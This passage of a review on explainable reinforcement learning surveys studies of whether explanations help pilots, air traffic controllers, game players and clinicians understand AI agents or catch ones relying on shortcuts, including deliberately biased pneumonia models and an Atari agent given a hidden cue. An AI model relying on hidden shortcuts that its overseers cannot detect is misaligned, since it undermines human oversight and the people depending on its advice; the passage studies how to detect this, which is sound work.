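The group found the forecasts hard to follow because they changed so abruptly during a fight, so it averaged them over regions already used in the air combat literature. In the offensive region, the agent's nose is within 90 degrees of the target. In the defensive region, the agent faces away from a target that faces it, and in the neutral region both face away. In the head-on region, which the group counts separately, each aircraft points within 45 degrees of the other. For each region, the group calculated what share of the total forecast came from each part of the reward, and called the largest share dominant. It also divided the regions into quadrants to compare mirror-image situations.

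In the first quadrant, at a distance of 2,000 metres, pointing was dominant in the offensive, defensive and head-on regions, and position was dominant in the neutral region. The group notes that a human operator might expect a defending agent to put more weight on getting behind its opponent. The designers could not have inferred the agent's preference for pointing from their own reward formula, which weighted pointing and position equally.

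The shares also differed between mirror-image situations. A pilot could judge this finding without knowing anything about neural networks, since left or right should make no difference when everything else is the same. The group then ran two mirror-image simulations against a target flying straight. The agent turned in both, but it closed in during the first and stayed back in the second. Twenty seconds into the second run, the agent's total forecast was highest for slowing down, mainly because of the position part, although the distance part was highest for speeding up. The group concluded that the policy was faulty, possibly because the random starting positions had left its training unbalanced.

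Someone who watched the two simulations would have noticed the fault without any explanation. The decomposition added a clue to the fault's source, which helps whoever has to retrain the agent. For a pilot, it would be most useful as a warning that the agent may treat the two sides differently in situations nobody has simulated.

### The price of a readable agent

The group's earlier agent fought in three dimensions, and its uneven results against a copy of itself led the group to look for explanations. To get readable ones, they built a simpler agent. It flies in two dimensions and has nine actions: eight combinations of changing speed and turning, and doing nothing. The group chose its inputs, relative angles and distance, to resemble what a pilot can perceive. They also kept the reward simple because a more complex one would have been harder to interpret.

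Each of these choices made the explanation easier for a pilot to read but took the agent further from real air combat. In two dimensions an aircraft can't trade height for speed, which is a large part of what a fighter pilot thinks about. The explanations also describe a simpler successor, so the agent whose behaviour had puzzled the researchers remained unexplained.

The drawbacks may be smaller for simpler tasks. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*, a thesis from Delft, applies the method to a controller that handles only the pitching motion of a model of the Cessna Citation 500. In a small comparison, the controller appeared to fly about as well with decomposition as without it, but training took considerably longer.

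Even a perfectly readable decomposition doesn't explain why each network makes its forecast. Suppose the imaginary adviser from the crossing-tracks example had separate rewards for safety and efficiency. It turns the western aircraft, and the display shows a high safety forecast for that turn. A sound policy would produce the same high forecast. The shortcut is in how the safety network recognises a safe turn, but the controller sees only the network's output. From that output, the controller can learn that the adviser made the turn for safety, which was never really in doubt, but not that it relied on a shortcut.

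Neither the air combat group nor He and colleagues report any test with pilots. We have to look to games for evidence on whether people without AI training can read such explanations.

### What players learned from explained agents

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 students, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of a map. At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, one saw bars for the six parts of the reward the agent forecast, one saw heatmaps of what each forecast depended on, and one saw both. At the end, the students described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

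Students who saw both the reward bars and the heatmaps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The bars had a significant effect of their own, and the heatmaps a marginal one. But no group got better at predicting the agent's actions over the session, and at three of the decisions the students with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined. When the agent did something counterintuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group beat random guessing. The explanations helped students describe the agent afterwards, but a pilot in flight mostly needs to predict what it will do.

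The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. It forecast heavy penalties for harming its own side, even for attacks on enemies, although once trained it never seemed to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Only eight students noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. Anderson and colleagues traced the flaw to the training algorithm. During training the agent made random moves to explore, some of which hit friendly units, and the algorithm included the penalties for those moves in the agent's forecasts. The forecasts did not change when training ended and the random moves stopped.

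A student could see from the bars that the forecasts were odd, but skill at the game, however great, would not have explained why. A fighter pilot who noticed an unusually pessimistic forecast could likewise report it, but would need an AI specialist to say whether it was a harmless leftover from training or a sign of a more serious problem.

Later, *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) put the parts of the reward into sentences to make them easier to understand, for example that one route passes dangerous blue obstacles and the other feels safer. The 81 participants had to predict whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a goal, without being told which objects carried a penalty. Of those given the sentences, 86% got both scored predictions right, compared with 67% of those given the average predicted reward for each route,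 63% of those given a heatmap of predicted rewards and 55% of those given no explanation. With about 20 people in each group, only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was statistically significant.

These sentences come from extra models trained alongside the agent, one for each source of reward, and not from the numbers the agent uses to choose. Actions picked by combining the models' forecasts matched the agent's actions 72% of the time, and more often where the influences were strong. People could use the sentences better than the raw numbers, but the sentences were further removed from the agent's decision than a true reward decomposition is.

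Unlike the work above, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an explanation can reveal a shortcut. The researchers trained an agent to copy an expert player of the game Breakout, and encoded the expert's most likely next move in a few pixels at the top of the screen. A control agent had random values in the same pixels. The researchers could not tell the two agents apart by watching them play. Of 31 students who watched both, 48% thought the agent with the shortcut had the more robust strategy, and 35% chose the control agent. After the students watched the same videos with heatmaps, 26% chose the agent with the shortcut and 58% chose the control agent.

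This is a real improvement, although four in ten students still did not pick the right agent. The shortcut was also very easy to see, because the cue had its own place on the screen and no part in the game. If an air traffic agent relied on the direction an aircraft came from, a heatmap would highlight the aircraft, just as it would if the agent's policy were sound.

The heatmaps for another game, Pong, needed more interpretation. While setting up its winning shot, an agent that won over 95% of its games depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked against one predictable opponent. They could conclude this because they knew that the opponent and the ball always moved the same way in response to the same play. A viewer who did not know this might have thought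 the heatmap was broken.

The most direct test of whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). Towers, Du and colleagues trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Guessing would give 25% correct.

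| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Heatmap of what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

People shown the reward forecasts did better than chance mainly because of one goal. Only the agent that was trying to lose a life expected negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing. With heatmaps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that this happens when the features people consider important for a goal differ from those the network relies on. Someone who assumes that the drone climbed because of the stone makes the same mistake.

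The participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how easy an explanation was to use, or how well they understood it, did not correlate with their accuracy. This is a reason to distrust any study that only asks pilots whether a flight explanation was clear. The participants' backgrounds, including what they already knew about AI, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy.

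The best explanation was just more examples of the agent's behaviour. But the researchers had picked goals that would lead to visibly different play. A video would help much less in telling apart two policies that nearly always act alike.

People were better at finding the cause of an agent's failure when they could see what would have made it act correctly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) had 70 people diagnose why an agent kept failing to make coffee in a simple version of Minecraft. All of them saw a video and snapshots of the failure. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of how the world would have needed to look for the agent to take the right action, for example with a missing object back in its place. Those 37 identified the cause significantly more accurately than the other 33.

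Readers need little knowledge to understand this form of explanation, because the image shows the kitchen and its objects, without scores or forecasts. The task was also easier than a pilot's in other ways. The participants knew that something had gone wrong and chose the cause from 16 combinations of object and event, which is closer to an accident investigator's work. The researchers had also deliberately overfitted the agent to an unchanging world, so that any change would disrupt it.

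### Explanations for air traffic agents

*Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) applies several of these methods to agents that keep simulated aircraft apart. One display uses Shapley values to mark which aircraft most influenced a decision. Another maps which action the agent would take across a range of situations. A third approach changes the agent itself, so that readable rules determine whether it follows its route or takes evasive action. In a study with 26 people from industry and research, understanding improved by 19% to 61%, depending on the task, and trust rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale.

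The gain in understanding is large for at least some tasks, and it is more informative than the gain in trust, which is desirable only if the agent is trustworthy. For the adviser that always turns the western aircraft, a Shapley display would mark that aircraft as influential, which a controller would expect of any sensible policy. But a map of actions could show that the adviser keeps turning the same aircraft after the order of arrival has reversed, if someone had thought to plot order of arrival against direction.

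## Do explanations help air traffic controllers judge an AI system's advice?

Several European projects have tested automated advice on working air traffic controllers, with and without explanations. The explanations mostly made little difference to the controllers' ratings, and many controllers preferred not to have them. The conclusions we can draw from this depend on what the researchers measured.

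Controllers accept advice when they carry it out, and agree with it when they think it is a good solution. Bonelli, Borst and colleagues point out in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* that a controller short of time may have to accept advice without agreeing with it. Felt understanding is a controller's belief that they know why the system gave the advice, usually rated on a questionnaire. Measured understanding is what the controller can demonstrate, for example by predicting what the system will do when the traffic changes. The imaginary adviser that always turns the western aircraft could score high on acceptance, agreement and felt understanding for as long as the western aircraft kept arriving second.

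### Advice made to resemble the controller's own

MAHALO, a project in the European research programme SESAR, asked whether an AI system should solve conflicts as the controller would, or show the controller why it solves them as it does. The project called these conformance (how closely the system's solution matches the one the human would have chosen) and transparency (how much the system shows of the grounds for its output). Bonelli and colleagues gave each combination a name:

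| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Low conformance | "Stupid AI": it does a strange thing and the controller doesn't understand why | "Peculiar AI": it does a strange thing but the controller understands why |
| High conformance | "Confusing AI": it does the right thing but the controller doesn't understand why | "Perfect AI": it does the right thing and the controller understands why |

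In the table, advice counts as right if it matches what the controller would have done. That is usually a fair test of the solution when the controller is experienced, but the system may have reached the same solution for quite different reasons. The imaginary adviser would at first count as "confusing AI". If someone added a display that falsely attributed its turns to closing speed, controllers would reclassify it as "perfect AI".

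Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report the main experiment. Of the 34 controllers who took part, the team analysed 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after finding errors in the data of the other two. Each controller first solved 36 short conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a simulated agent that handled the routine work and, when two aircraft came into conflict, proposed a new heading for one of them. The proposals came from three kinds of adviser:

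- The personal adviser imitated the individual controller. The team had too few solutions from each person to train a network, so it looked for consistent patterns in them and built the advice from those.
- The group adviser was a neural network trained on the controllers' pooled solutions, 720 for the Italian experiment and 1,296 for the Swedish one.
- The optimised adviser ignored the controllers' preferences. It used a formula that treats other aircraft as repelling and the destination as attracting, and reinforcement learning adjusted how early it acted and how much separation it aimed for.

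The least transparent display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The next added a diagram marking in red the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close to another. The most transparent display also had text explaining the solution, including the adviser's target distance between the aircraft as they passed. Every controller dealt with two conflicts, A and B, under all nine combinations of adviser and display, making 18 runs.

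| Experiment | Agreement | What controllers usually did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Higher for optimised advice than for the other two | Accepted optimised advice as given, altered the rest slightly |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference between advisers | No significant difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | Lower for group advice than for the other two | Accepted personal advice as given, often altered the rest |
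| Sweden, conflict B | Lower for optimised advice than for the other two | Accepted personal and group advice as given, often altered optimised advice |

Conformance clearly mattered, but not always in the direction the project expected. Part of the reason is that the personal advice was poorly tailored to individual controllers. It was based on only six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much room they left. In conflict A, the Italian controllers who saw only the heading line rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice. The optimised adviser also differed between the countries, aiming for a separation of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and over 10 in Sweden, where it gave its advice later.

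An earlier project, MUFASA, got a clearer result by giving controllers disguised versions of their own past solutions as advice. Westin and colleagues report that the 16 controllers agreed with this advice more than with other advice, accepted it more often and responded to it faster.

### What the ratings of understanding followed

Transparency had no significant main effect on any of MAHALO's measures, and the trend was slightly negative. Westin and colleagues sensibly suggest that this was because the fuller displays showed controllers the adviser's target separation, so those who preferred a different distance could see that they disagreed. The team found that, with fuller displays, controllers whose usual separation was close to the optimised adviser's generally responded as well or better, while those whose separation was further from it generally responded worse.

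This let controllers make a better-informed decision about the solution. Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should aim at this rather than at getting people to accept more advice. But the displays showed controllers what the adviser was trying to achieve, not what had led it to choose that aircraft or that turn. The diagram was based on the positions and speeds of the aircraft, so a diagram for the imaginary adviser would look the same whether the adviser was following the order of arrival or the direction.

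After each piece of advice, the controllers also rated the statement "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" from 1 to 6. In Italy, these ratings did not differ significantly across the nine combinations of adviser and display. In Sweden, they differed significantly for both conflicts, but follow-up tests did not show which pairs of combinations differed. The spread of the scores suggests that the Swedish controllers found group advice hardest to understand in conflict A and optimised advice hardest in conflict B. They also agreed with this advice least in each conflict.

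More information hardly changed the ratings. For group advice in conflict A, the middle half of the ratings ranged from 3 to 6 with the heading line alone and from 3 to 5.3 with either of the fuller displays. For personal advice, the middle half was already between 5 and 6 with the heading line alone, which left little room for improvement.

The Swedish controllers therefore seem to have felt that they understood advice when it was close to what they would have done. They may have taken "I can understand why" to mean little more than "I can see why someone would do that". This is a reasonable way to answer, but a controller who answered this way would give the imaginary adviser a 6.

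In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) draw a much stronger conclusion from MAHALO. They write that "confusing AI" brought the greatest benefits, and that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. This is plausible as a finding about acceptance, though the mixed results for personal advice make it less certain. But it is circular as advice about oversight, because the overseer's job is to find out whether the system is doing the right thing and will keep doing it.

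*Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a summary of the MAHALO project on the European Commission's CORDIS research portal, suggests that if a system works badly, more transparency should lower controllers' agreement with its advice. MAHALO did not test a badly working system. It also did not test one that gave good solutions for bad reasons, so its results can't tell us whether a more transparent display would have helped anyone notice such a system.

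### Understanding a solution without an explanation

ARTIMATION, another SESAR project, compared explanations of advice from a genetic algorithm that searches for good flight paths much as Falcon does. The algorithm scores paths on their length, their number of changes of direction and how long any conflicts last.

Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested it on 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students who were about to finish their training. Each participant watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the algorithm's solution for up to a minute, drew the solution they would use themselves and answered questions. The solution appeared in one of three ways:

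- The "black box" display showed the solution alone.
- The heatmap added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where paths led to conflict.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and a version for a controller who acted late.

The "black box" was less black than its name suggests. It gave the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft, which is similar to the information that MAHALO kept for its most transparent display. Participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, and the averages were:

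| Statement | Conflicts | Solution alone | Heatmap | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand" | Easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| "The solution was easy to understand" | Hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" | Easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" | Hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

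These figures probably do not cover all 21 participants. Every average is a whole number of ninths, which suggests nine people. They are likely to be experts, because respondents in a companion table of nearly the same form were neutral about using the plain solution in future and against using the other two, and Hurter and colleagues describe the experts' views the same way. With nine people, the gap between 4.33 and 4.22 is equivalent to one person giving a rating one point lower.

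For the whole sample, Hurter and colleagues merged the answers to the two statements into a single score because they were correlated. On that score, people felt they understood the plain solution significantly better than the storyboard. But the score combines two different questions, since someone can find a solution easy to follow without knowing why the algorithm chose it. The table suggests that the displays affected only how easy the solution was to follow.

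People may have felt they knew the reason equally well without an explanation because they didn't need one. A controller who sees two aircraft converging and a turn that separates them already has a reason for the turn. Whatever the display, the ratings fell by nearly a full point from easy conflicts to hard ones. We would expect this if people were judging how well they could make sense of the solution themselves, rather than how well they understood the algorithm, which works the same way in easy and hard conflicts.

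The experts' comments support this reading. They were unsure what parameters the algorithm used, and some wanted more information and training on how it worked before they would trust it. But some also noticed that it did not use one of their own strategies, spreading changes over several flights so that no single flight lost too much. This fits how the algorithm worked, since it scored solutions partly on the number of turns. The experts had learned something true about the basis for its choices by comparing its solutions with their own, but the ratings of understanding did not capture this.

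The students rated their understanding significantly higher than the experts did, and they also trusted the advice more. In the discussions afterwards, experts tended to treat their own solution as the standard, while students treated the algorithm's solution as equal to their own and more often began to doubt theirs. The students are unlikely to have known more about the algorithm than their instructors, so their higher ratings probably reflect this openness.

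All 11 experts preferred the plain solution, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Of the 10 students, six chose it, three chose the heatmap and one chose the storyboard. Participants worried that the heatmap could hide important information on the radar and that the storyboard could distract a controller from other traffic. These are good reasons to keep such displays off a busy radar screen, but they don't show whether the displays could help someone find a fault in the algorithm.

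Controllers' disagreement with a system's advice was as poor a guide to the reasons behind it as their agreement. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, combine the lessons of the two projects and note that users rejected some valid solutions only because they would have solved the conflict differently.

### When controllers want a reason

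In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. They described an imaginary AI system that proposes turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another, and asked whether the controller would want an explanation in each of 11 situations. Most explanation studies begin instead with a display that researchers have designed.

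Seven of the eight controllers wanted no explanation when the advice matched their own assessment, and the eighth wanted the option of asking for one. When they doubted whether to trust a new system, five thought an explanation unnecessary, and one said that a distrustful controller would probably be sceptical of the explanation too. When they disagreed with the advice, only half needed a reason. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports afterwards, a task they ranked among the least important.

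These preferences make sense for a controller with a busy sector and little time. But the system's reliance on a shortcut goes unnoticed while the controller agrees with its advice, and hardly anyone would look at an explanation then. By the time the controller disagrees, the system may already have proposed a bad turn.

The controllers were more curious about patterns across cases. Six of the eight wanted an explanation if the system gave different advice for two conflicts that looked alike. They also wanted one if it kept giving priority to the higher of two equally urgent aircraft, which is very similar to always turning the western one. One controller asked whether the higher aircraft might be faster. That is worth asking the system, but it also shows how easily an expert can think of a plausible reason for an arbitrary pattern. The interviewers had also pointed the pattern out, whereas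 a controller on shift would have to notice it among hundreds of other decisions.

Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, found a similar preference for short reasons at the right moment. In three rounds of workshops in Toulouse between 2023 and 2024, eight experienced instructors and three student controllers helped design CODA, an assistant that takes over routine, non-critical tasks when the traffic, the workload or the controller's estimated mental state calls for it. The controllers wanted a brief reason when CODA offered to take a task, with details available on request. They did not ask for richer or more frequent explanations, although one complaint was that "you cannot see what CODA is doing". They also wanted more time to refuse, since the prototype's five seconds were far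 too short.

Veyrié and colleagues therefore designed the explanations to help controllers check a transfer of work, not to show how the system reaches its decisions. They did not measure understanding or performance, and they restricted CODA to tasks that do not affect the separation between aircraft. A controller who is satisfied with a one-line reason for a routine handover might want a fuller explanation before relying on the same system to keep aircraft apart, but would have even less time to read it.

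### Trust that comes from use

TAPAS, a third SESAR project, tested neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe two three-day simulations with Spanish operational staff.

In one study, controllers used a tool that detected conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and ranked possible instructions by how likely they were to solve the conflict. The tool had no separate component to explain its choices. Instead, the designers gave controllers details of each conflict, such as the time left and the predicted separation, and expected them to understand the solutions without further explanation. The controllers agreed that this was enough. But they tended to accept an instruction that solved the conflict even when they disagreed with it, so the researchers could infer little from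 acceptance about what the controllers thought of the solution, let alone the reasons behind it.

In some runs the tool malfunctioned while it was acting on its own. The controllers noticed every time and took over, which Valle and colleagues say they expected from well-trained staff. This is encouraging, but a malfunction is easier to catch than a shortcut because it leaves a conflict unsolved on the radar. A system that relies on a shortcut keeps solving conflicts until circumstances change.

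The team trained the tool on 2019 traffic in sectors run from Barcelona but tested it in two sectors run from Madrid. The paper does not discuss this change as a test of whether the tool decides for the right reasons. A cue that worked only because of Barcelona's routes would have been less useful in Madrid. Good advice there is therefore better evidence of sound reasons than good advice in Barcelona would have been, although the traffic came from the same year and country.

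In the other simulation, staff who balance traffic against capacity a day ahead used a tool that did come with explanations. A decision tree imitated the network's choices and gave the arguments for and against delaying each flight. Participants found the explanations appropriate but sometimes obscure, and the tool far more detailed than they needed in daily work. They said they already trusted CASA, the algorithm that allocates delays in Europe today, because it solves the problem, even though it is a black box to them.

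Valle and colleagues conclude that trust in a system matters more to users than explanations do, and that this trust comes mainly from using the system and can be quickly destroyed by one bad failure. This is probably an accurate account of how trust develops, but such trust rests on the system's track record, so it will be misplaced in cases the record does not cover. The evidence is also thin. It came from observation, questionnaires and discussions, and the paper does not give the number of participants.

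### What controllers found wrong with Hawk and Falcon

The most useful explanations in these projects showed controllers an intermediate judgement they could compare with their own. In sessions that Procter and colleagues describe, controllers thought aloud as they watched Project Bluebird's two agents, Hawk and Falcon, which Carvell and colleagues had earlier put through an examination marked by instructors. The display circled the "relevant aircraft", those that limit what the agent can safely do with a selected flight. For Falcon, it also drew the agent's plans.

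At one point Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind might catch up with it. The controllers worked out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft gains one nautical mile every five minutes. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another.

This diagnosis addresses the agent's reasons as well as its instructions. It will probably hold in other cases, since it identifies a type of situation that Hawk misjudges. The controllers didn't need to know about AI to make it, because deciding which aircraft matter is part of their job. A developer could also act on it by finding and changing the rule for catching up.

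The same display did not help the controllers work out why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that, in their view, it should have allowed to navigate for itself again. The display showed which aircraft Hawk treated as relevant, but this did not explain the continued headings.

The controllers found Falcon harder to interpret, even though it showed them more. Falcon first looks for the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector. It then identifies the aircraft that constrain it, then those that constrain them, and finally works out all their paths together. The reason for one turn may therefore lie in the paths of several other aircraft. They saw the benefit of having complete plans, but one controller called the display "a lot to interpret".

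Procter and colleagues also found that controllers could understand an agent and consider it safe but not trust it if its technique fell short of their standards. They present all their findings as preliminary. They do not say how many controllers took part. Nobody watched the agents without the displays for comparison, so controllers might have spotted some of the same faults from the instructions alone.

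### From rules and optimisers to neural networks

Explanations of neural networks may be less useful than the explanations in these studies. Hawk follows written rules, so its list of relevant aircraft can come directly from the tests it uses to decide. Falcon and the genetic algorithm in ARTIMATION work towards goals that their designers wrote down, so a developer could correctly tell a controller what those goals are. For a trained network, someone would first have to estimate which aircraft influenced the decision, usually by feature attribution, and the estimate might not reflect how the network actually decided.

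MAHALO and TAPAS used neural networks to solve conflicts, but neither showed controllers how a network had arrived at its advice. The group adviser in MAHALO learned from images of the same diagram that controllers saw on the fuller displays. Controllers could therefore see the network's input, but not which parts of the diagram the network used.

ARTIMATION did try feature attribution on a less urgent task, predicting delays at take-off. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers saw bars for the factors that made a delay longer or shorter, calculated by three methods. The controllers preferred one method but criticised all three, because they could not see what the chosen factors had to do with operations. Experts are well placed to make this complaint, and it might mean that the model relied on the wrong things. It might equally mean that the factors had unhelpful names, and it would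 take an AI specialist to find out which.

None of these projects reports testing whether controllers could predict the system's advice for a new situation. Such a test would not have been hard to add. After the last run in MAHALO, for example, the researchers could have shown each controller a new conflict and asked which aircraft the adviser would turn, and which way. Comparing the answers for the three displays would have shown whether the extra information had taught the controllers anything about the adviser. Ratings of understanding are not a reliable substitute, as the Ms. Pacman experiment showed. Testing whether controllers can detect a shortcut would also have required an adviser that relied on one, and none of the projects built one for that purpose.

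## Do explanations help doctors notice a model that relies on the wrong thing?

Medical researchers have run the experiment that is missing from air traffic control research. They gave doctors a model that relied on the wrong thing, showed some of the doctors an explanation, and checked whether those doctors made fewer mistakes than the rest. The researchers chose at random who saw the explanation, so a clear difference between the groups would have to come from the explanation.

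### A pneumonia model that responded to age

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the most direct of these tests in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. They recruited 457 clinicians (hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) in 13 American states for an online survey of nine cases. Each case gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or more than one of these. Their accuracy was the proportion of correct judgements.

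The first two cases came without AI, to establish a baseline. The next six came with a model's rating for each disease. In three of these, the ratings came from a standard model, and in the other three they came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Of the 457 clinicians, 226 saw the model ratings with heatmaps of what the ratings depended on, and 231 saw the ratings alone.

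The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to estimate age from an X-ray, then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine instead of the lungs. Low density in those bones is a sign of a patient's age.

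| Advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the clinicians' lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have had no effect or helped a little. Even if they recovered 7.2 points, the clinicians would still have been about 4 points less accurate than without the biased advice. With the standard model, the heatmaps appeared to add 1.5 points, which is also small compared with the uncertainty.

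The clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing diseases that patients did not have (a loss of specificity), according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. Jabbour told the publication that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and had expected participants to notice that something was wrong with the model.

The trial scored diagnoses, so it did not directly measure how many clinicians noticed that the model relied on the wrong thing. Some may have noticed but agreed with the diagnosis for other reasons. Others may have rejected it without looking at the heatmap, because it did not fit the patient's symptoms. When a biased model was wrong, clinicians could catch the error from either the patient's own test results or the heatmap. A controller who oversees the imaginary adviser that always turns the western aircraft has only an explanation to go on, since every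 turn is correct until the wind changes. The clinicians did badly even though their task was, in this respect, easier than the one experts face when a model relies on a shortcut.

### What a heatmap can and cannot show

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) note in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that a heatmap shows where a model focused but not what it focused on. A doctor who sees fluid under a bright patch and assumes that the model responded to it may be wrong, because the model may have responded to something else in the same area.

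This limitation can't fully explain Jabbour and colleagues' result, because in their example the location alone showed that the model relied on the wrong thing. The signs of pneumonia are in the lungs, so a doctor didn't need to know what the model had picked up from the collarbone. But the doctor did need to know that the prediction was based on the highlighted area, and then to conclude that it deserved very little trust. Jabbour makes a similar distinction in the University of Michigan article, where she says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

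Some clinicians may have understood the heatmap but drawn the wrong conclusion. Pneumonia is more common in old people, so a doctor who realised that the model was responding to age might have thought this was a good reason for its prediction. But the doctor already had a good idea of the patient's age, so treating the prediction as new evidence would mean counting age twice.

An odd heatmap can also come from a useful model. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* describes a test on suspicious findings in breast images. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists concentrated on the lesion itself. The radiologists found the heatmaps unintuitive at first and rated them the least useful form of help. Heatmaps alone did not make them more accurate,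 but heatmaps shown together with the model's certainty improved their accuracy by 2.8%. A radiologist who distrusted every model whose heatmap left out the middle of the lesion would have rejected good advice. Doctors would need to have seen many heatmaps from sound models to know which oddities matter.

Even a heatmap chosen for its faithfulness to the model may add little to doctors' accuracy. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) compared 16 heatmap methods and chose the one most truthful to the model's decision process. They then asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours called gliomas on 25 MRI scans each. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap, according to the systematic review *Which explainable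 AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). The gain from adding the heatmap, about seven more correct answers out of 875, was not statistically significant. When the explanations led surgeons to change their answers, 31% of the changes were wrong.

The model was 88.0% accurate on its own dataset. If it did about as well on these scans, the surgeons could have scored nearly the same by copying it every time. To do clearly better, they would have had to identify its wrong predictions, and the heatmaps do not seem to have helped them much with that.

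### Measuring overreliance

The clinicians in the Michigan trial showed overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. One proposed cause is automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine over one's own judgement. In an editorial published alongside the trial and quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues warn that the usual time pressures on clinicians would probably make such errors worse.

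Overreliance is easy to overestimate, because a hard case can mislead the doctor and the model in the same way. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation that accounted for this with a comparison group, in which the AI ran in the background and doctors never saw its suggestions. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who did not see it. The difference was not statistically significant, and doctors would probably have given many of the matching diagnoses without seeing the suggestion. The Michigan trial's estimate of the benefit from heatmaps does not have this problem, because clinicians in both groups saw biased advice.

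Nicolson and colleagues define reliance more strictly, by comparing the model's estimate with the clinician's own. A clinician over-relies by following the model when its estimate is worse, and under-relies by not following it when its estimate is better. Nine sonographers and one obstetrician in training estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, 65 in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw the model's prediction, and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation. The last improvement was not significant.

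The model's average error was 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done best by copying it. In the final stage they under-relied on the model, ignoring its better estimate, about twice as often as they over-relied on it, which is the mistake most researchers worry about. The task was close to the clinicians' work, but they had no training in it, so experts doing their usual job might behave differently.

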